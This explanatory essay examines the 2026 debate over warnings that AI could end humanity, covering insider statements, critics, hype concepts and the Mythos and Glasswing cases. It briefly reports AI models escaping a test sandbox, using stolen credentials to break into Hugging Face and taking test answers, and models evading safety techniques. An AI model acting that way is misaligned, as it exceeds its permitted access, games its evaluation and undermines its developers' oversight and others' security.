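# AI risk, hype and expert opinion: how to assess warnings about dangerous AI

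## The dispute over warnings that AI could end humanity

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) say that it could kill everyone or permanently leave humanity unable to control its own future. Researchers call either danger an existential risk. Critics reply that the danger is imaginary, that warnings about it help sell AI, or that they distract from harm AI already does. Specialists have argued about this for decades. The argument reached a wide audience in 2023, when well-known scientists and executives began signing open letters about it. It reached a much wider one in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

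### The resignation and the answers to it

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who speak soberly to the press had voiced fear in private. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic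 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time a senior employee who was staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He called the risk from existing models low, but worried about what AI might become once it improves itself. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how AI would kill people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned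 they are".

Within two days, two of the best-known figures in the field had given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed a "not unreasonable estimate", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the board of its non-profit foundation that same week, saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

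The statements that headlines grouped together as support for Coxon were different claims, though they did loosely support Coxon. Hubinger gave a probability for the death of every human within ten years. Christiano gave no number, and his near-term fear was losing control of AI. He expects that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment than they have now, people will permanently lose control of it, and then most of them could die. Hinton agreed that someone else's round number was reasonable, but he has also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) set that remark beside his own range of 10% to 20%.

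The critics also disagreed with one another. Some suspected that the posts were advertising. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". But she also asked why anyone would want to say such a thing and pleaded with investors to stay away from the company, which weakens the idea that the posts were good publicity.

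Other critics thought the fear was genuine but the danger was a fantasy. The computer scientist Cal Newport made this case most fully. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that making today's language models bigger will not be nearly enough. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that he thinks the Anthropic staff are really afraid of "agents". These are ordinary computer programs that describe a goal to a language model, carry out whatever step the model suggests, record what happened, and repeat the process. Millions of programmers use them every day with little trouble. The dangerous ones have hacking tools and few safety checks, and run for days with nobody watching. Newport's remedy is to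 stop building that kind. He guesses that the companies build them out of a quasi-religious belief in salvation by technology.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, said it is easy to get caught up in a "doom loop".

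Neither side did much that week to help an outsider choose between them. Newport's case depends on whether AI systems could make the discoveries that human researchers have not made, but he dismisses that idea as a "rhetorical crutch" without arguing against it. Hubinger gave a number without explaining how he reached it. Both may have better reasons than they could fit in a short post.

### What the warnings are about

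These companies make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. By late 2026 these systems can do a lot of expert work. Anthropic's models write the large majority of the code added to its codebase, and on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* recounts.

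Those two facts matter to the dispute because AI research consists largely of code and mathematics. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. At present, people direct the design of each new generation of models, with growing help from the current one. If models took over most of that work, each generation could be better at it and produce the next one sooner. It is unclear whether this loop would speed up, since computing power might run short or the necessary experiments might be hard to hurry. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that AI might be close to recursive self-improvement, and Scientific American reported that critics were unconvinced.

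People like Hubinger fear the loop of AI systems designing their successors when it is combined with misalignment, a flaw in a system's goals. Such a flaw may not show until the system has more ability or more freedom to act. The faster each generation follows the last, the less time people have to find the flaw before the system starts designing its successor.

People in the field half-jokingly call their personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe "p(doom)". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put his at 99.99%, and Elon Musk has said about 20%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who founded the company AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks the event "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These numbers are hard to compare because some people mean extinction, others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control that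 leaves everyone alive, and many give no date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could describe many outcomes. Two people who both say 10% may therefore expect very different outcomes. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, whereas a passenger told that an aeroplane had a 10% chance of crashing would not board it.

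The word "doom" also covers different ways AI could cause a catastrophe. In misuse, people do the harm and AI makes it easier. For example, a small group might use AI to shut down a power grid or to design a biological weapon that it could not have designed alone. In loss of control, the AI system itself acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop it. These risks need different remedies, because restricting who can use a model doesn't help if its own developers cannot control it.

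AI is also already causing harm. When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had earlier forced out, complained that he was "skipping over" discrimination, hateful language and sexual images of women made without their consent (Fortune, 2023). The list of current harms has since grown to include lost jobs, deepfakes and rising power bills.

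In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. They found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the test they were working on. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at about the same time. The damage was real and nobody had told the models to cause it, so Marks cites these incidents as evidence that developers lack reliable control. Newport cites the Hugging Face break-in as negligence, arguing that OpenAI took an ordinary technology, removed its restrictions and failed to secure it properly. Both descriptions fit the facts. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

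### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The September posts followed three collective statements. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No laboratory stopped. The list of signatories included a fake signature in Xi Jinping's name, and several people on it said they had never signed, according to the website Neuron Makers.

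Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, OpenAI head Sam Altman and hundreds of other experts signed it. Fortune (2023) described the statement as a call for urgent regulation, but it names no measures, which is probably why so many people who disagree about measures could sign it.

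*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face disclosure, is longer and more careful. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it by the next day, and roughly 1,400 had by September. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They warn of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and they say that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI research. The statement does not mention "extinction" or demand a stop. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that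 many of the signatories "don't want a pause" but want to have the option.

Within three years, the signatures were coming from inside the AI companies, and the request had shrunk from halting development to having the means to slow it down later. A reader can see this as realism or as a way to sound responsible without giving anything up. The number of signatures shows that worry about losing control of AI is not a fringe opinion inside these companies, but it doesn't show what share of the staff hold it, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign.

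### Sincere, true, or too loud

In much of the September quarrel, people were answering different questions: whether those who issue the warnings believe them, whether the warnings are true or at least well supported, and whether the warnings get more attention than they should. An answer to one settles very little about the others. Newport, for instance, thinks the Anthropic staff mean what they say but are wrong, and he still wants the authorities to step in, because people who believe such things run reckless experiments.

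The best evidence that a warning is sincere is what the person gives up to make it. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He does still own shares in OpenAI. This evidence is weaker for people who stay in their jobs, like Hubinger, though the Axios reporters who had talked with dozens of insiders over several months also found them increasingly "spooked" in conversation. A company can profit from an employee's honest fear, so the commercial motive has to be examined separately.

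A person's motive for giving a warning doesn't show whether it is true or false. Burglar alarm sellers profit from the fear of burglary, but burglaries do happen. Assessing Hubinger's claim requires evidence about how much AI research the models can take over, whether alignment methods that work on current systems will keep working on stronger ones, and whether people can notice a failing system in time to switch it off. Insiders do know some relevant things that others don't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them. That is a good reason to listen when they describe what the models can do, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of the odds of extinction, an event nobody has observed.

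Attention is the easiest of the three to measure and the easiest to misread. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million in two days, and Coxon's passed 100 million. Lichtenberg (2026), who compared them in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, doubts that the argument had changed much. The audience had changed, as public opinion had turned against data centres early in 2026. Lichtenberg also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, and each person it persuades repeats it to others. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the view count is not evidence that Coxon is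 right or that the warning is hype.

Whether 100 million views is too many depends on what else those people would have read about, and on how low the chance of human extinction must be before it can be ignored. Mitchell's 2023 complaint was about how much attention such warnings should get, and it would still apply even if Hinton turned out to be right.

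## What hype is and how to recognise it

People who call an AI warning "hype" may mean that it is false, that the speaker has something to sell, or only that they are tired of hearing it. Philosophers of science use the word more narrowly. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, defines hype as exaggerating the benefits of a technology, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides the risks or leads the audience to conclusions the evidence doesn't support. On this account, going beyond the evidence isn't enough to make a claim hype, because all scientists have to do it to make the predictions people want. For example, they study some patients and draw conclusions about all patients.

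Hype can arise without a false statement or any wish to mislead. In 2016 the Washington Post reported that a stem cell experiment had "stunned" Stanford researchers by helping a stroke patient walk. The trial had 18 patients and could show whether the treatment was safe, but not whether it worked. Six of the 18 had serious adverse effects. The lead researcher warned against overselling the results, but also told the paper about a 71-year-old wheelchair user who was walking again. A reader could easily have concluded that stem cells cure strokes.

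Exaggerated warnings can mislead in the same way. In 1995 news agencies reported that a common type of blood pressure drug might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60%. The studies behind the figure covered only short-acting versions of the drug at higher than normal doses, and the danger was mainly to people who already had heart disease. Some patients stopped taking their medicine. Intemann calls this kind of exaggeration alarmism and uses "hype" only for exaggerated hopes.

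That division is hard to maintain for AI. A company that announces that its model can break into almost any computer is both advertising the model and warning about it. *The hype effect*, an experiment in which 622 Americans watched news clips about technologies such as self-driving cars, covers exaggeration of both good and bad outcomes. In this broader sense, hype means claims about a technology, hopeful or fearful, that go beyond the evidence in a way likely to mislead.

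### Criti-hype

Critics of a technology can also spread hype, by accepting its makers' inflated claims and turning them into warnings. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, and the Vice podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI. One of Vinsel's targets was the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Social media companies had told advertisers that they could steer people's behaviour, and the film-makers believed them and were horrified. They might have been less frightened if they had first checked how well targeted advertising works.

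A warning is criti-hype only if the makers' claims are inflated. If the claims are accurate, the warning is ordinary criticism. So anyone who calls the fear of self-improving AI criti-hype needs some evidence that the models are weaker than their makers say.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) uses "hype" differently, to describe AI companies criticising their own products to make them sound powerful. This accusation is about the companies' motives and doesn't settle how powerful their products are.

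### Errors, guesses, lies and justified alarm

A forecaster who reads the evidence fairly and turns out to be wrong has made an honest error, not hyped the subject. It is fairer to judge a prediction by what people could have known at the time than by its outcome, because an exaggerated claim can also come true by luck.

Speculation is harmless as long as the speaker labels it. A researcher might say that people could lose control if AI systems take over AI research and nobody solves alignment first. The claim becomes hype when it is repeated without those two conditions, which can easily happen when an interview is summarised in a headline.

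A sincere person can hype something without lying, because lying requires the speaker to disbelieve what they say. Some writers treat Theranos, the company that promised many medical tests from one drop of blood, as a case of hype. Intemann thinks fraud is the better word, because the company made up claims about what its technology could do.

Justified alarm is the hardest to tell apart from hype, because it can also rest on thin evidence. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt noticed that the eggs of her laboratory mice were deteriorating. Someone had washed the plastic cages and bottles with the wrong detergent, and a chemical called BPA had leaked out. Manufacturers were using BPA in baby bottles at the time. Hunt began warning the public, and the industry called her alarmist. Her study was small, and results in mice may not apply to people. But Hunt thought it better to risk being alarmist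 than to risk widespread harm to children's health, and Intemann considers that defensible. How much evidence a warning needs depends partly on the consequences of giving it wrongly and of not giving it at all, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

This reasoning causes a problem when the danger is human extinction. If worse outcomes need less evidence, the worst possible outcome seems to need almost none, and no warning about it could count as hype. I think we can avoid this problem by separating two claims a speaker might be making.

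High stakes can justify taking precautions on weak evidence, but they don't make the event any more likely. Someone can honestly say that the evidence is weak and we should prepare anyway, but anyone who says the event will probably happen needs evidence that it's likely, however terrible it would be.

### Exaggerated compared with what?

Calling a claim exaggerated implies that the evidence supports a weaker one. A critic who calls Hubinger's figure of more than 10% exaggerated must therefore think the evidence favours a lower number. If the critic thinks the evidence favours no number at all, the objection is to false precision, and it applies equally to a confident estimate of 0.1%.

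Researchers have tried to measure hype by counting how often news stories mention benefits and risks. Intemann shows why equal mention of both is a poor standard for judging hype. In one study of North American articles about the gene-editing tool CRISPR, 61.4% discussed risks or concerns, which seems balanced, but many of those articles focused on designer babies, a remote prospect, when errors in the editing itself were a more pressing problem. Giving both sides equal space is also misleading when the evidence strongly favours one.

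People can judge an AI system against different baselines, such as last year's model, a human expert or a free tool. The same system can be much better than one baseline but disappointing compared with another, so two people can disagree about whether it is "overhyped" even if they agree on the facts.

### Four tests

A reader who can't check a claim directly can still ask some questions about it:

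- Is it specific? "AI will change everything" gives nobody anything to check. A useful claim names what the system does, how often and by when.
- Can other people examine the evidence? Outsiders may need the data, the model itself, or at least a report from a tester who doesn't work for the company.
- Could it turn out false? Probabilities make this awkward. If the chance of extinction within ten years is 10%, people will most likely still be here in ten years, and their survival would refute very little. It helps to ask what the speaker expects to see in the next year or two, and what would make them lower the number.
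- Does the speaker report what counts against the claim? Failed attempts, awkward results and the size of the sample all belong here.

These tests show how far a stranger should rely on a claim, not whether it is true. A company can be right about something it keeps secret, and an advertisement can be accurate. A failed test matters more the more certain the speaker sounds.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company explained that people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment that might prove mistaken. Headlines soon called the AI too dangerous to release.

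OpenAI was fairly specific about the kinds of misuse it feared, but it didn't estimate how much harm to expect. Outsiders could read the technical paper and try the small model, but they couldn't try the larger one that the warning was about. OpenAI did report that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Even on familiar topics, it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time.

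The warning could also be proved wrong, and to a large extent it was. In August 2019 two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the full-size model, and no wave of machine-written propaganda followed. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some misuse could have gone undetected, but propaganda on the scale feared would have been hard to miss.

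What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2 was mostly speculation, labelled as such, but the headlines were hype. Critics of the industry still cite GPT-2 as the first time an AI company raised a false alarm. That is a bit unfair to what the company wrote, though OpenAI must have known how "we are not releasing it" would sound. The fear was wrong about GPT-2 but reasonable about the technology, since cheap machine-written spam did arrive some years later, with much stronger models.

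### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In the system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic gave the large increase in capabilities as the reason. Instead, Anthropic (2026) set up Project Glasswing with Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others to secure important software. The company's security team wrote that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

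This was much more specific than the GPT-2 warning, but at first outsiders could check very little of it. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, and Anthropic argued that publishing the details would be irresponsible. That is a good reason, but a bluffing company could give it too. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an unnamed expert who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and thought it smelled "overhyped".

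Two things made the claim easier to check. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a step up over earlier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic also began publishing a hash for each flaw it had reported or planned to report. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and nobody can work out the text from it. Once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This stops the company from rewriting its findings unnoticed, but it doesn't show that a finding is a real flaw.

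The best review of the evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It separates finding a flaw from building an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw), two abilities that the public debate had treated as one. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval: three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said that the two models were equally good. They had some reason to, because several early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others were too easy for both models to show a difference.

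The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious recorded flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small, free models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking ability was not just hype, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

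Rob Wiblin was similarly torn in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, answering the title's question with "I'm 50/50 on that". He hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which had published an alarmed explainer days after the announcement.

### Counting the fixes

By November critics could compare Glasswing's promise with its results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's figures, only 217 of them marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, the people who look after the software. The ledger also listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity called the result a "staggering failure".

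Anthropic (2026) gives 629 fixes for the same date on its own dashboard. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered Anthropic. The choice of baseline matters even more. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings gives a fix rate of 0.6%, while dividing 629 by the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers gives 12%. The first calculation includes tens of thousands of candidates that no maintainer had seen, so it is a poor measure of whether the flaws are real but a good measure of how slowly the programme turns findings into repairs.

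Anthropic admits that the bottleneck is human review. According to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October, and people had reviewed about 6,000. The company also publishes a "true positive" rate of 94.2%, which is easy to misread because it covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked and includes real bugs that someone else had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic does well on the fourth test here, since it explains all this on the dashboard and discloses in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it lowered three of its totals after finding duplicates.

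The clearest exaggeration was about severity. Anthropic had announced thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, based on Claude's own ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the maintainers' rate held for all 6,009 findings that the outside firms confirmed, about 3,000 would be high or critical, and Anthropic's claim of "thousands" could still be correct. But that rate may not hold, since curl's maintainer rejected 19 of 34 later reports from Anthropic and confirmed only six, all as low severity.

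VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This does not prove the flaws are harmless, because there could be few attacks simply because defenders heard about the flaws first, which was the purpose of the programme. And the danger Anthropic warned of was attackers getting hold of such a model, which the restriction was meant to prevent.

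Cornelißen, who runs a small AI scanning project, notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Neither fact makes the arithmetic wrong. Anthropic also had an interest in sounding impressive, and it was right about exploits.

### Unsupported dismissal

Sceptics can also make unsupported dismissals, which deny a capability or danger more firmly than the evidence allows. Saying "Anthropic has not shown this" expresses only doubt, and it was a fair response in April. The expert Marcus quoted said roughly that, while accepting that some of the results were probably real.

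That week, Yann LeCun responded to AISLE's post about smaller models by writing, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," as quoted in TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s…*.

The remark does badly on the same four tests. It isn't specific, since "drama" could mean the public panic or the abilities that Anthropic described. AISLE's claim gave readers some evidence to examine, but it concerned recognising flaws, and most of Anthropic's advance turned out to be in exploiting them. "Self-delusion" is a claim about other people's minds that hardly anything could refute. LeCun also mentioned nothing that counted against his view. He had little room to do so in five words, but anyone who posts a p(doom) could make the same excuse.

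If he meant only that people were panicking too much, he may have been right. GPT-5.5, which was close to the early version of Mythos Preview, launched publicly without a catastrophe. If he meant that the model was nothing special, the British tests and Epoch AI's index count against him.

### The general case that AI is oversold

*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, argues that AI does much less than its sellers promise and that "AI" is a marketing term for quite different technologies. They say a language model produces likely sequences of words without understanding them, and readers supply the meaning, as they do with any text. So fluent answers are poor evidence of competence. Employers can still use the promise of AI to justify replacing skilled people with a worse service. Bender and Hanna think people who predict paradise and people who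 predict doom both mistakenly treat these programs as minds in the making. They advise asking what a system automates, how it has been tested, and who benefits.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more selective in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They accept that generative AI, which produces text and images, is a real advance, though companies oversell it. Their main target is predictive AI, which organisations use to guess who will commit a crime, do well in a job or drop out of college. One of their best examples is a competition in which 160 teams received detailed data on thousands of families and tried to predict how the children's lives would turn out. The most complicated models did barely better than a simple formula with four variables. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is partly because there is a limit to what anyone can know about a person's future,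 so a bigger model won't necessarily help.

The argument about prediction has held up better than the argument about language models. Their record in code and mathematics makes it implausible that language models only sound competent, whether or not they understand anything. Older remarks about a plateau, such as those in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, have also held up poorly. LeCun now defends a narrower position, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He grants that language models are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but doesn't think they can lead to human-level intelligence.

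None of this settles how dangerous AI is, because AI can be dangerous without being useful. A tool that wrongly labels people as likely criminals is dangerous because it doesn't work, and overselling it increases the harm by putting it in more courts. Marcus makes a related point about Mythos, that AI can do harm without being generally intelligent. Glasswing's low fix rate weakens the claim that AI is making software safer, but if the unrepaired flaws are real, attackers could still use them.

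Loss of control is different, because an AI system would need great ability to escape the people responsible for it. Evidence that AI is weaker than advertised is therefore reassuring about this risk. Evidence that it is stronger is a reason to worry more, but not a sufficient one, since a very capable system might still do what its developers intend.

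## Whether company warnings serve to sell AI

Much of what outsiders know about the dangers of frontier AI comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after its staff said that AI could kill everyone. Readers can reasonably ask whether the warning was partly meant to help sell the shares.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks company warnings about AI help to sell it, whether or not anyone planned that. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he accepts that the risks can be real but says a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing seems more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he reasons, it can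 surely also handle some of a customer's work emails.

Other critics go further than Serazio and treat the warnings as worthless. Their argument runs:

1. Calling a product dangerous makes it seem powerful.
2. Companies that need investment gain from seeming powerful.
3. The loudest warnings about AI come from those companies.
4. So the warnings are no evidence that AI is dangerous.

The first three claims could be true and the fourth false, because people sometimes profit from telling the truth. A statement by someone who gains or loses by being believed is called interested testimony. Courts regularly hear such testimony, and they usually give it less weight rather than exclude it.

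In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but he argues that their fear serves to justify the business. If AI could kill everyone, the reasoning goes, conscientious people had better build it before someone worse does. Such fears helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. This reasoning explains why people who put the chance of extinction above 10% still go to work at an AI company. It doesn't show that they are wrong about the chance. Seymour argues that separately, on the ground that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. If he is right, that counts against the warnings no matter who gives them or why.

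### Does danger sell?

Danger makes a product look powerful when the harm comes from the product working. A warning that criminals could misuse a model is a bit like a missile maker boasting about destruction. A warning about loss of control is closer to a car maker admitting that its brakes fail, which no car maker would boast about.

Anthropic gave investors both kinds of warning in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights the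 disclosure that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

Two editors at the news site TechCrunch disagreed about such incidents, in a discussion that the Chinese site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Kirsten Korosec thought that reports of models breaking their limits were showing off, perhaps unintentionally. Sean O'Kane thought the recent reports looked less like polished publicity than like signs that companies don't fully understand their own models. Both could be right about different audiences, since a model that can break into Hugging Face may impress an investor but put off an office manager who has to decide whether to allow it on the network.

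Some investors treated the danger as good news. Two days after Coxon resigned, Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the threat might help the companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He said of the attention, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the tour on which a company courts investors before selling shares. But the investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some investors feared the talk would prompt the White House to take a stake in the company.

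On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. On the next trading day Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, closed 3.3% lower and its rival AMD lost 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% in Japan, as 凤凰网 reported in *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and keep making money from the ones they had.

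One day's share prices are weak evidence, and oil had also climbed above $108 a barrel that day and US borrowing costs had jumped. Still, the two reactions suggest that investors distinguish between a company saying its product is dangerous and saying it should therefore build less of it. The second premise of the sales argument holds up reasonably well for the first message but badly for the second, at least for chipmakers and those who had bet on OpenAI.

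Investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). So the warnings in the prospectus did not scare buyers away. Nobody knows whether they attracted any, because Anthropic's revenue had just grown by 45% in three months, which would have tempted investors anyway.

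If Anthropic thought extinction was a selling point, one would expect its prospectus to emphasize the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes that danger very seriously, read the filing closely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concluded that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound like a normal company. Someone with his views might find any prospectus too calm, but playing down the danger to people buying its shares still suggests that Anthropic does not see fear as its best pitch. The prospectus does have a long risk section, at 69,800 words against 15,600 in Meta's when that company went public, but shareholders can sue a company that hides a known risk, so Anthropic's lawyers have every reason to include everything.

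The evidence about ordinary customers supports the same conclusion, and some of it comes from Serazio's own research. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements invite people to let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or handle a eulogy. In their paid advertising, then, companies promise convenience, which fits poorly with his claim that people will adopt AI only if they think it good enough to "kill us all".

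Warnings about danger probably help sell AI most in cybersecurity. An organisation that hears a model can break into its software has good reason to want to use that model before attackers do, and Anthropic offered that chance with Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. The warning was good for business, but outside tests supported much of it.

The April announcement may also have hurt Anthropic's business. It pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The government did not publish the order, which by Anthropic's account cites national security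 authorities, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the company's warnings contributed to the order. But a company that describes its product as a matter of national security risks having the government restrict it on those grounds.

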